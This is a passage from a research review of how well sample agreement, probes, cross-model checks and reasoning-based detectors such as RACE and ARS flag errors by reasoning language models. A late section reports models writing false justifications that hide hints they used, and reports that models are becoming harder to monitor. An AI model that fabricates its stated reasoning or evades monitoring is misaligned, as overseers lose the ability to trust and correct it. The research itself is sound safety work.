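| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47.0% → 33.9% | 38.8% → 27.3% |
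| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21.4% → 15.0% | 18.6% → 11.4% |

With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, but the remaining errors were more alike. The difficulty of the remaining questions doesn't fully explain this. Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode, and the errors were still more alike with reasoning on in all nine cases with enough questions to compare. Several of these differences could be due to chance, so the main evidence is that all nine were in the same direction.

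Wrong samples can give the same answer even when other samples are right. If six samples are right and two give the same wrong answer, the measure is 1, yet the disagreement is easy to see. Althoubi computed the share of questions on which every sample gave the same wrong answer, but withdrew that figure because it depends on how many questions a model still gets wrong.

The published figures do limit how common unanimous errors can be. These errors occur only on questions the model gets mostly wrong, so with reasoning on, they can affect at most about 3% of MATH-500 questions, but up to 34% of GPQA questions. The AUROC ceiling also limits w, the share of wrong answers that are unanimous. Since c can't exceed 1, the AUROC is at most 1 − w/2, so w is at most 2 × (1 − AUROC). Using the agreement between samples as the score, Althoubi found AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.94 on MATH-500 for the two reasoning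 models, so at most 16% and 12% of their wrong answers were unanimous. On GPQA the AUROCs were 0.74 and 0.77, which would allow about half. Self-consistent errors are therefore a minor problem for these models on MATH-500, but could be a major one on GPQA.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gives a more direct figure for GPQA, though mainly for models without reasoning training. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. gpt-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Since 52% of its majority answers were wrong, about 71% of its errors had high agreement. For the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, the share of errors with high agreement was 48% when it answered directly and 39% when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. So reasoning, at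 least when it is prompted, doesn't always increase the share of errors with high agreement.

Ding also tested Anthropic's Claude models, which reason internally even when asked for a direct answer. With ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions, claude-opus-4.7 was wrong on about 20, and about 15 of those wrong answers had at least 80% agreement among the samples. That would be a very high share for a frontier model, but 48 questions are too few to estimate a general rate reliably.

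The 58% accuracy is suspiciously low, since Althoubi's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right on 63% of GPQA samples. Ding notes that some GPQA questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled, and a good model will look unanimously wrong on a question whose answer key is wrong.

### Asking the question differently

Ordinary samples differ only in their random draws, so changing the question might expose errors that resampling doesn't. On multiple-choice questions, the simplest change is to shuffle the options, which Ding did on 48 GPQA questions. gpt-4.1-mini's majority vote picked the same option text in all three orders (the original and two shuffles) on only 35% of questions, and gpt-4.1's did on 56%. Much of the agreement on a letter therefore depended on the order of the options. Shuffling would expose that false agreement, but it also changed right answers. gpt-4.1-mini's majority-vote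 accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though 48 questions are too few to measure the drop precisely.

Many errors remain after this treatment. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), when the large language models used for comparison gave the same answer in all eight option orders, that answer was still wrong 18% to 22% of the time. Changing the wording also leaves errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions that gpt-4.1 answered in Ding's study, it was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, despite their different prompts, though on average only two or three people tried each question.

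*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models repeat known medical mistakes when the same clinical situation appears in superficially different forms. It measured consistency as agreement between a model's roles as generator and evaluator, not between samples. More consistent models repeated the mistakes more often, even after an adjustment for medical knowledge. But within a single model, consistency on a topic didn't predict whether the model would repeat the mistake on that topic. A measure like this might help someone choose between models, but not decide which of one model's answers to double-check.

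### Signals from inside the model

A model's activations can differ between right and wrong answers even when its samples all agree. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, probes on the model's own activations scored 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors, where semantic entropy was at or near chance. The probes still did clearly worse on these errors than on errors that vary across samples, so the activations seem to carry only part of the information that the samples lack.

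Cho and colleagues report a larger advantage on TruthfulQA, where their probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 on the same four models for which semantic entropy scored 0.55 to 0.60. But these scores aren't directly comparable, because the probes were tested on answers that the researchers supplied, including a right and a wrong one for each question. Semantic entropy has one value per question, so it can't distinguish between the two. The advantage also disappeared on ordinary question sets, where asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true worked about as well as probing its activations.

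Probes also need labelled examples from the right kind of question. When Cho and colleagues trained probes only on TruthfulQA, the probes scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. Neither study tested probes on long reasoning traces.

### A second model as a check

If different models make different mistakes, a second model can expose an error that the first one always repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. This is encouraging, but the Llama model is five times larger and presumably got many of those questions right, so the figure doesn't show how often two models agree when both are wrong.

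One proposed remedy feeds the first model's answer to a second model and trains a probe on the second model's activations. The AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ rose from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.879 with the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's probe scored 0.874 by itself, so most of the gain with that model may come from its greater knowledge.

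Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare only the answers, which also works for models whose activations are private. They add two quantities:

total uncertainty = disagreement within the model + extra disagreement with other models.

Suppose a model outputs 18 in every sample, while two other models always output 12, a third outputs 15 and a fourth outputs 18. The disagreement within the first model is 0. A random answer from the other models differs from 18 with probability 0.75, so adding disagreement with the other models raises the total to 0.75. Hamidieh and colleagues use a graded similarity between texts instead of an exact match. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including GSM8K with a chain of thought. Two samples from each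 of the five models detected errors better than ten samples from one model. Disagreement with the other models separated right from wrong answers best when a model's own samples agreed most, which is when answer entropy fails.

For stronger models, Ning Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how strongly errors correlate. The correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. Changing the model therefore helps, but errors are still far from independent. Liu gives a formula for how often a panel of M models will unanimously choose the same wrong answer:

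s^M · E[(1 − p)^M],

where p is the chance that a model gets a question right, which varies from question to question, and s is the chance that a wrong model picks the most tempting wrong answer. Take four models that are each wrong 30% of the time, with s = 0.5. If their errors are independent, they share a wrong answer on 0.05% of questions. If they all fail on the same 30% of questions, the figure is 1.9%, and with s = 0.9 it is nearly 20%.

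Liu's panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 was almost never unanimously wrong on MATH-500 or AIME, but it was on 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of MMLU-Pro questions. The GPQA figure represents six questions, two of which were grading mistakes. The percentage is low partly because the panel was unanimous on only about 26 of the 198 questions, and 23% of those unanimous answers were marked wrong. The panel's overall GPQA accuracy was only 37%, far below that of Althoubi's much smaller reasoning model, so something in the set-up may have gone wrong.

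### Do different models make the same mistakes?

They often do, especially on multiple-choice questions:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
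- *FinExam-10K* (2026) found 188 finance exam questions that all 17 tested models got wrong. On 41 of these, all 17 chose the same wrong option. Three quarters of the 188 questions lacked some of the context needed to answer them, so not all of these failures reflect a shared misconception.
- In Ding's small test, gpt-4.1 and claude-haiku-4.5 were both wrong on 15 GPQA questions and chose the same option on ten, about twice as often as their general preferences for certain letters would predict.

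These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%. Their figure covers all the questions on which one model made a self-consistent error, including those the other got right, while the 87% covers only wrong answers. Multiple choice also makes models more likely to agree on a wrong answer, because it offers far fewer wrong answers than an open maths problem does. With four options, two models that each pick a wrong one at random will agree a third of the time.

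The correlation also seems to grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards and found that, when two models were both wrong, more accurate models gave the same answer more often, particularly if both were accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a measure that adjusts for agreement by chance. This makes cross-checking harder, because a second model is most useful when it is both capable and different from the first. A larger model can check a small one, but a frontier model has only its peers to check it, and their mistakes are the most likely to match its own.

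## What does it mean when the reasoning differs but the answers agree?

If ten samples give the same final answer, the answer entropy is zero, however much their reasoning differs. Quite different situations can produce this result:

- All the routes are valid. The two correct solutions to the cyclist problem, for example, reached 25 miles by different methods.
- A flawed route leads to the right answer. Crossing out the two 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, but the same trick fails on nearly every other fraction.
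- Flawed routes lead to the same wrong answer. Several samples could each misremember a different fact and still name the same wrong city.

Whether it matters that answer entropy treats these cases alike depends on what the user wants to know.

### When is it safe to ignore the reasoning?

If only the answer's correctness matters, a measure shouldn't penalise different valid reasoning. Two independent methods that both give 25 are probably better evidence than one method repeated, so counting the difference as uncertainty would make some of the model's best-supported answers look doubtful. Flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer doesn't matter for this purpose either.

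Even when the answers agree, a flaw in the reasoning matters to anyone who uses the reasoning itself, such as a teacher who hands out a worked solution or a developer who trains a new model on sampled traces. The same flawed method may well give a wrong answer to the next question.

When different flawed lines of reasoning lead to the same wrong answer, the reasoning could even help predict whether the answer is right. The useful sign is a contradiction, because if two traces state incompatible facts, at least one of them is wrong. A difference in method isn't enough, since two valid solutions can use different methods. But if a model writes the same flawed trace every time, neither the reasoning nor the answers will disagree. *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* uses the term "reasoning hallucination" for one kind of flawed trace, which is coherent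 but factually incorrect and leads to a persuasive wrong conclusion.

### Scoring the reasoning along with the answers

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, built a detector called RACE that looks for contradictions between traces. (This is not the group that introduced self-consistency.) Their example comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The question asks for the headquarters city of the multinational company that Robert Smith founded. A 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 answered four times:

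| Company in the trace | Final answer |
|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble, then "Smith & Nance" | New York City |
| A company that became part of Ogilvy | New York City |
| Smith Barney, through a "William A. Smith" | New York City |
| "Smithson's Insurance" | Washington, D.C. |

New York City was wrong. The 3-1 split has an entropy of 0.56 nats, which indicates some uncertainty, but the traces are much stronger evidence of it. Each of the four traces settles on a different company, so at most one can be right. New York is a natural guess for the headquarters of almost any American multinational, which probably explains the agreement better than any knowledge of Robert Smith.

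RACE takes its inspiration from a standard formula for the joint entropy of the trace R and the answer A:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R, A | Q).

The last term is the mutual information between trace and answer, which also appeared in the decomposition of answer entropy. The joint entropy would be a poor error detector. Suppose a model has two equally likely traces. If both lead to 12, the formula gives 0.69 + 0 − 0 = 0.69. If one leads to 12 and the other to 18, the answers disagree, but the formula still gives 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.69. RACE avoids this problem by adding up four separate scores, three of which loosely correspond to the formula's terms, instead of computing the formula.

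First, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reduces each trace to the few steps that lead to its answer. In the preprint of the paper, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained this model:

1. The distilled DeepSeek model wrote traces and answers for 12,576 questions from another set that requires combining facts.
2. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote six summaries of each trace, with instructions to leave out abandoned ideas but to keep any mistakes.
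3. The researchers kept the summaries from which Qwen could reach the same answer as the original trace, and chose a short one.
4. They discarded it unless an entailment model gave every step a score above 0.9 for following from the original trace.
5. They trained the Llama model on 2,000 of the remaining examples.

The resulting summaries are about 85 to 100 tokens long. RACE then compares one main response, for which the model always takes its most likely next token, with five ordinary samples. Its four scores are:

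- Reasoning consistency. An entailment model estimates the probability δ that each step of the main summary contradicts each sampled summary. The score is Σ w(j) · average δ(j), where j runs over the steps and the average is over the samples. The weight w(j) reflects how strongly the Llama model's attention links step j to the answer.
- Answer uncertainty. This is an existing measure called SINdex, which groups answers with similar embeddings and multiplies each group's share by the average similarity within the group before computing the entropy. Five answers that agree in slightly different words therefore score just above zero. With an average similarity of 0.95, for example, the score is −0.95 ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05.
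- Alignment. This measures how poorly the main summary predicts the sampled answers. If the main trace leads to New York, a sample that says Washington raises the score.
- Internal coherence. This is the share of named people, places and organisations in the full main trace that are missing from its summary. A high share suggests that the model considered many ideas it didn't use.

The alignment score corresponds only loosely to the mutual information in the formula. In the model whose traces lead to 12 and 18, each trace determines its own answer, so the mutual information is high, which lowers the joint entropy. But the main trace predicts half of the sampled answers badly, which raises RACE's score.

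Wang and colleagues tested seven reasoning models on four sets of factual questions. The table shows the range of AUROCs for the six models they ran themselves, leaving out the full DeepSeek-R1, which they accessed through its developer's service. SelfCheckGPT uses an entailment model to estimate how strongly the sampled answers contradict the main one, without grouping them. The last column shows results for an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model prompted to think step by step.

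| Method | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SQuAD | HotpotQA, prompted Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.52–0.56 | 0.60–0.66 | 0.45–0.54 | 0.64–0.80 | 0.77 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.69–0.75 | 0.74–0.85 | 0.66–0.72 | 0.57–0.72 | 0.72 |
| SINdex | 0.74–0.78 | 0.77–0.89 | 0.65–0.73 | 0.70–0.79 | 0.77 |
| RACE | 0.78–0.81 | 0.81–0.91 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.80 |

RACE beat every existing method in 27 of the 28 combinations of reasoning model and question set. The exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where semantic entropy scored 0.80 and RACE 0.77.

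### Why did semantic entropy do so badly?

On HotpotQA, semantic entropy was barely better than chance. SINdex also uses only the final answers and scored about 0.2 higher, so the answers contain more information about a reasoning model's errors than semantic entropy captures. Most of RACE's lead over semantic entropy therefore comes from scoring the answers differently, not from using the reasoning.

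One possible cause is likelihood weighting. In their preprint's appendix, Wang and colleagues name the entailment model that grouped the answers but don't say how they weighted the groups. In the main text, they explain that they couldn't run semantic entropy on DeepSeek-R1 without access to output probabilities. The counting form doesn't need probabilities, so they must have used the likelihood-weighted form.

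The weighting probably did little harm if it averaged the probabilities per token, because a model is usually almost certain of its answer after a complete trace. All the samples would have similar weights, and the result would be close to simple counting. Without averaging, long answers would lose nearly all their weight, so the entropy would mostly reflect length.

The grouping is just as suspect, because two-way entailment is harder to satisfy when answers are longer and include different details. If nearly every answer forms its own group, all questions have about the same entropy and the AUROC approaches 0.5. Wang and colleagues adjusted SINdex's similarity threshold specifically to handle long outputs.

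SelfCheckGPT's results show that an entailment model could find useful disagreement in these same answers without using probabilities or groups, which is consistent with both explanations. On the prompted Qwen2.5 model, semantic entropy and SINdex both scored 0.77, so neither the weighting nor the grouping is always harmful. Most likely, one or both worked poorly on the kind of answers that reasoning models write. The experiment didn't test the counting form on short extracted answers, so 0.52 to 0.56 is not a fair estimate of how well answer entropy works.

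### How much does the reasoning add?

A fairer comparison is between RACE and SINdex, the score RACE itself uses for answers. On HotpotQA, adding RACE's other three scores to SinDex consistently raised the AUROC, but only by 0.03 to 0.04.

Wang and colleagues also tested each score separately on five of the models. Reasoning consistency alone scored 0.75 to 0.80, about the same as answer uncertainty alone (0.74 to 0.78). Alignment scored 0.67 to 0.69, and internal coherence was close to chance at 0.51 to 0.57. Removing reasoning consistency from RACE lowered its score by 0.02 to 0.03, while removing answer uncertainty lowered it by 0.01 or less on four of the five models.

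These results seem to show that the reasoning is at least as informative as the answers, but the two scores aren't cleanly separated. In the example summary that Qwen received as a guide, the last step states the answer. If most summaries end this way, the reasoning score partly measures whether the answers contradict each other. That would explain why the reasoning score does so well alone and why RACE barely needs a separate answer score. Comparing the summaries without their last step would show how much the earlier steps contribute.

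Comparing the original traces worked much worse. Their consistency alone scored 0.58 to 0.66 on HotpotQA, and RACE with original traces in place of summaries scored 0.75 to 0.79, about the same as SINdex. This is probably because an original trace includes ideas that the model later rejected. Two traces might both settle on New York after one considered Chicago and the other Boston, and an entailment model could easily count that difference as a contradiction.

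The evaluation of RACE covers only factual questions, with no maths or science benchmarks. The researchers set a 2,048-token limit and excluded questions on which the main response hadn't finished reasoning, which probably removed some of the hardest. The most important limitation is that the labels record only whether the final answer matches the answer key. If RACE flags a right answer because its reasoning is flawed, that counts as a false alarm. According to the preprint's abstract, the method works "even when the final answer appears correct", but researchers can't use these labels to test whether it finds faulty reasoning behind right answers.

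### Does it work on maths?

*Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, ARS, with RACE and semantic entropy on two maths sets and on factual questions. DeepSeek-8B here is the distilled model based on Llama.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: GSM8K | MATH-500 | TriviaQA | DeepSeek-8B: GSM8K | MATH-500 | TriviaQA |
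|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| RACE | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| ARS | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

RACE did no better than semantic entropy for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, but it led by 0.07 to 0.10 in the other maths comparisons. The MATH-500 scores are imprecise because the test portion had only 125 problems.

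There are also reasons to doubt the baselines. RACE scored 0.50 for DeepSeek-8B on TriviaQA, while Wang and colleagues reported 0.82 for the same model and question set. The other sampling methods also scored at chance in the test where RACE scored 0.50, so something in the set-up may have gone wrong. On MATH-500, semantic entropy scored 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, but Althoubi found an AUROC above 0.9 for the same model using the agreement between samples. Althoubi used the same sampling temperature and a similar number of samples. This gap is far larger than any gain RACE made by using the reasoning, and much of it could come from differences in how the two studies extracted, compared and graded answers.

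ARS doesn't compare traces at all. It tests whether the answer would survive a small disturbance once the trace is complete. The model finishes its reasoning, and the software adds random noise to its hidden state (the numbers in a late layer of the network) at the last token of the trace. The model then writes an answer from this altered state. During training, the software does this six times per question, and the model itself judges whether each new answer matches the original. The stability of the answer is

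α = P(new answer agrees with the original),

where the probability is over the random noise.

Zhang and colleagues use these judgements to train a small linear layer on the model's internal representations of its answers. If z is the new representation of the original answer, z⁺ that of an agreeing answer and z⁻ that of a disagreeing one, training minimises

−log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / (exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(z, z⁻)/τ)) ],

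where s is cosine similarity, τ is a constant and the sum runs over the disagreeing answers. This moves agreeing answers closer together and pushes disagreeing ones away. A simple classifier then reads the new representation and predicts whether the answer is right. After training, ARS needs only one response per question and no added noise, but it does need access to the model's internals.

In the decomposition of answer entropy, ARS concerns the uncertainty that remains after a trace, not the disagreement between traces. Feng and colleagues found that little of this uncertainty remains, even when the answer is wrong. Adding noise may help because it can reveal that another answer was close, even if ordinary sampling would almost never produce it. Zhang and colleagues report that stability alone classified 80.7% of GSM8K answers correctly, but this figure is hard to interpret without the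 model's accuracy. If the model was right on 90% of the problems, labeling every answer as right would classify 90% correctly.

They also tried altering the text of the trace instead of the hidden state. On TruthfulQA, deleting or masking words lowered the AUROC from 0.87 to about 0.75, and having the model rewrite the trace lowered it to 0.50. For the rewriting, which they call a paraphrase, they prompted the model to insert two or three plausible but incorrect or unrelated pieces of information. The result is therefore little evidence of whether harmless rewording would change an answer.

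### Grouping solutions by strategy

None of these methods identifies which differences between correct solutions reflect a different mathematical approach. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, do this to study what RLVR removes. They split the entropy of a complete response Y as follows, where p is the probability of a right answer, v is the share of right answers that have valid reasoning, and h is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome:

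H(Y) = h(p) + (1 − p) · H(Y | wrong) + p · [h(v) + (1 − v) · H(Y | right but flawed) + v · H(strategy) + v · H(Y | strategy)].

The last two terms apply only to valid solutions. Different valid routes contribute to H(strategy), while different ways of writing out one route contribute to H(Y | strategy). Flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer has its own term, and flawed routes to a shared wrong answer contribute to H(Y | wrong). The formula separates the three cases, but it can't be used to detect errors because applying it requires already knowing which answers are right and which reasoning is valid.

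The exponential of H(strategy) gives an effective number of strategies. If a model uses one valid strategy for 60% of its correct solutions and another for 40%, that number is 1.96. If training changes the split to 90% and 10%, it falls to 1.38, which is 71% of its earlier value. If the model is right every time, answer entropy is zero before and after training.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six RLVR methods. They sampled solutions to a fixed set of 200 problems, used a model to judge whether the reasoning was valid, and checked the groupings of solutions against human judgements. The trained models kept between 84% and 99.9% of their variety of strategy, so every method lost some, though often very little. Models that kept more strategies also tended to solve more MATH-500 problems within 64 attempts, but the comparison covers only six trained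 models of one size and five of the other.

They didn't test whether the variety of strategies predicts errors, but they found that wrong responses had higher token entropy than right responses to the same questions in all 12 comparisons, clearly so in ten. Answer entropy can't capture this difference because it has only one value per question. The trace may therefore help identify which response is wrong, even if much of the difference is in wording rather than strategy.

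### Does the written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

Contradictions between traces are contradictions in the model's reasoning only if the model used the reasoning it wrote. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hint.

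A trace can still be useful even if it doesn't mention a hint. Exame also reports on a 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed because they didn't mention the hint passed other tests of faithfulness.

Newer models may depend less on what they write. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. One test measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news account,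 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

That test measures what a model can do without a trace, not how much it relies on a trace when it writes one. But the test does make it harder to assume that the written steps produced the answer. In the Robert Smith example, the model might have selected New York early and then generated a different company to justify it each time. The traces would contradict each other even though all three answers came from the same guess. Similar traces could also come from different internal computations.

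Unfaithful traces can still be useful for finding errors. RACE's AUROC depends only on whether contradictions tend to accompany wrong answers, and a model that invents a different justification each time may well be guessing. But the score can't establish that the model reasoned in several conflicting ways. The link between contradictions and errors could also weaken as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so Wang and colleagues' results may not hold for newer models.

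## How well does answer disagreement predict errors on maths and science benchmarks?

Disagreement between a reasoning model's final answers is a useful but far from reliable sign of error. With eight samples per question, its AUROC is usually between 0.7 and 0.8, though it reaches about 0.9 on competition maths and drops to 0.6 for one model on grade-school problems. Most of these figures come from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and they vary partly because the studies chose questions and defined errors differently.

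### The broadest test

Del and colleagues used the widest range of questions. They tested two models trained with RLVR, gpt-oss-20b (at high reasoning effort) and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The 17 question sets were GSM8K, the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, GPQA Diamond (198 of the GPQA science questions) and 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro.

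For each question they generated ten responses, then repeatedly drew two, five or eight of the ten at random and averaged the results over the draws. In each draw they graded the most common answer, breaking ties at random, and used the fraction of samples that gave this answer as the confidence score. This score ranks questions exactly as answer entropy does with two samples, and in nearly the same order with five or eight.

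They compared agreement with verbalized confidence on a scale from 1 to 100. When they drew several samples, they averaged the confidence scores for the majority answer. The combined score is the simple average of agreement and verbalized confidence. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three models. The science average covers eight sets, including health, economics and engineering.

| Questions | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 5 | Agreement, 8 | Verbalized, 2 | Verbalized, 8 | Combined, 2 | Combined, 8 |
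|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.633 | 0.682 | 0.707 | 0.719 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.824 |
| AIME | 0.826 | 0.859 | 0.900 | 0.672 | 0.817 | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| MMLU-Pro maths | 0.661 | 0.741 | 0.776 | 0.811 | 0.849 | 0.855 | 0.887 |
| Maths average | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.734 | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.663 | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.768 | 0.808 | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| Physics | 0.706 | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.761 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 0.838 |
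| Engineering | 0.746 | 0.819 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.830 | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| Science average | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.758 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Law | 0.614 | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.585 | 0.594 | 0.654 | 0.681 |
| Humanities average | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.704 | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

The two-sample figures are easy to interpret because two answers either match or don't. Let d(wrong) be the share of wrong answers that came with a mismatch, and d(right) the same share for right answers. Then

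AUROC = ½ + ½ · [d(wrong) − d(right)].

On GSM8K, an AUROC of 0.633 means that mismatches were about 27 percentage points more common for wrong answers than for right ones. At most one of two different answers can be right, and the study picked one of them at random, so at least half of the picks from mismatched pairs should be wrong. Since about 94% of all the graded answers were right, the mismatch rate for right answers can't be much more than 2%. Adding the 27-point difference puts the rate for wrong answers below 30%, so the second sample repeated more than 70% of the wrong answers.

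More samples help because a wrong answer that repeats across two samples may not repeat across eight. Agreement was still improving between five and eight samples in all three subject areas.

### Does verbalized confidence stay ahead?

Del and colleagues conclude that agreement doesn't overtake verbalized confidence with up to eight samples. This is true of the averages for maths, science and humanities, but not of every question set. With eight samples, agreement was ahead on AIME (0.900 against 0.817), law (0.668 against 0.594), physics (0.794 against 0.786) and engineering (0.835 against 0.830). It was already ahead on AIME and law with two samples.

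Agreement's leads in physics and engineering are small enough to be chance, and the one in physics comes mainly from gpt-oss-20b. But they fit the general trend of agreement catching up as samples are added. Between two samples and eight, verbalized confidence's lead over agreement shrank from 0.092 to 0.028 in science and from 0.071 to 0.013 in the humanities. Verbalized confidence had almost stopped improving after five samples, so agreement might well come out ahead with 20 or 30, although few users would pay for that many long traces.

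The large lead on AIME is partly due to the choice of prompt. In the main experiment, Del and colleagues prompted each model to reflect on its doubt and hesitation. When they compared several prompts, simply asking for a number worked better in maths, especially on AIME.

### Two samples and a stated number

Combining agreement with verbalized confidence worked much better than using either alone. With two samples, the combined score reached 0.842 in maths, higher than agreement (0.794) or verbalized confidence (0.814) with eight. The same was true in science and the humanities.

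Much of this follows from how the combined score is calculated. With two samples, agreement is 1 if the answers match and 0.5 if they don't, so a match raises the average of agreement and verbalized confidence by 0.25. A question with mismatched answers can only outrank one with matching answers if its verbalized confidence is more than 50 points higher. The score therefore mostly sorts questions by agreement, then uses verbalized confidence to order the many questions that would otherwise tie. For example, two questions with matching answers and verbalized confidences of 95 and 60 have the same agreement but combined scores of 0.975 and 0.80. Changing the relative weights of the two parts made little difference to the AUROC as long as both had some weight.

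A second sample therefore adds information beyond the confidence that a reasoning model states after a long trace, which had been in doubt. The correlation between stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers was lowest with two samples and rose with more, which fits the finding that further samples improved the combined score only slightly.

Del and colleagues also report that agreement and verbalized confidence combine best in maths, and suggest this is because reasoning models are trained most heavily on maths. That finding depends heavily on AIME, which has only 60 problems but counts as much in the maths average as sets with over 1,300 questions. With two samples, adding agreement to verbalized confidence raised the AUROC by 0.108 in maths and 0.044 in science. The gain was 0.223 on AIME, but only 0.058 on GSM8K and 0.044 on MMLU-Pro maths, close to the science gain. Without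 AIME, agreement between eight samples would have an average AUROC of 0.74 in maths, slightly below the science average. So the study is weak evidence that disagreement is a better error signal in maths than elsewhere.

### Why the scores vary so much

The AIME results are based on very few errors. With eight samples, gpt-oss-20b's majority answer was right on 98.2% of the 60 problems, so it made about one error. An AUROC based on one error only shows where that question falls in the ranking. Qwen3-30B made about eight errors and the DeepSeek model about 15. For Qwen3-30B's AUROC of 0.880, a standard formula gives a 95% margin of roughly ±0.16.

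The study's own margins are narrower because every draw uses the same questions and only the samples change. Each draw takes eight of the ten samples, so any two draws also share at least six. The margins therefore measure how much the AUROC varies with the choice of samples, but not how much it would vary with a different set of 60 problems.

On GSM8K, which has many questions, agreement predicted errors much less well for Qwen3-30B than for gpt-oss-20b or the DeepSeek model. With eight samples, the AUROC was 0.597 for Qwen3-30B, 0.759 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.767 for the DeepSeek model. Sampling settings can't explain the gap between Qwen3-30B and the DeepSeek model, since both ran at a temperature of 0.6 with the same rule for excluding unlikely tokens. Qwen3-30B tended to repeat its mistakes, and its two-sample AUROC of 0.570 implies that the second sample repeated about 85% of the wrong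 answers in the first. Voting raised its accuracy only from 95.4% with one sample to 95.7% with eight.

Some of those mistakes may be correct answers, because GSM8K's answer key contains errors. About 57 of Qwen3-30B's majority answers were marked wrong. If 1% of the answer key were wrong and the model solved all of those problems correctly, 13 of the 57 would be correct. Removing them would raise its AUROC only to about 0.63, so a few bad labels can't account for most of the gap.

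Subject seems to matter more than difficulty. With eight samples, the highest AUROCs after AIME were in engineering, physics, chemistry and MMLU-Pro maths (0.78 to 0.84), and the lowest were in history, law and computer science (0.67 to 0.69). Difficulty alone doesn't explain the low AUROCs, because the models were right on about 85% of computer science questions and only 74% of engineering questions. One plausible reason is that slips in a long calculation lead to many different numbers, while a mistaken belief about a legal rule leads to the same option every time. GSM8K doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because reasoning models now make few slips on such short calculations and most of their remaining errors have other causes.

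Ranking models by AUROC is risky because each model's score depends on the particular questions it gets wrong, and the AUROC ceiling can fall even as a model improves. The models in this study were also sampled at different temperatures, 1 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.6 for the other two.

### Does longer reasoning make disagreement less informative?

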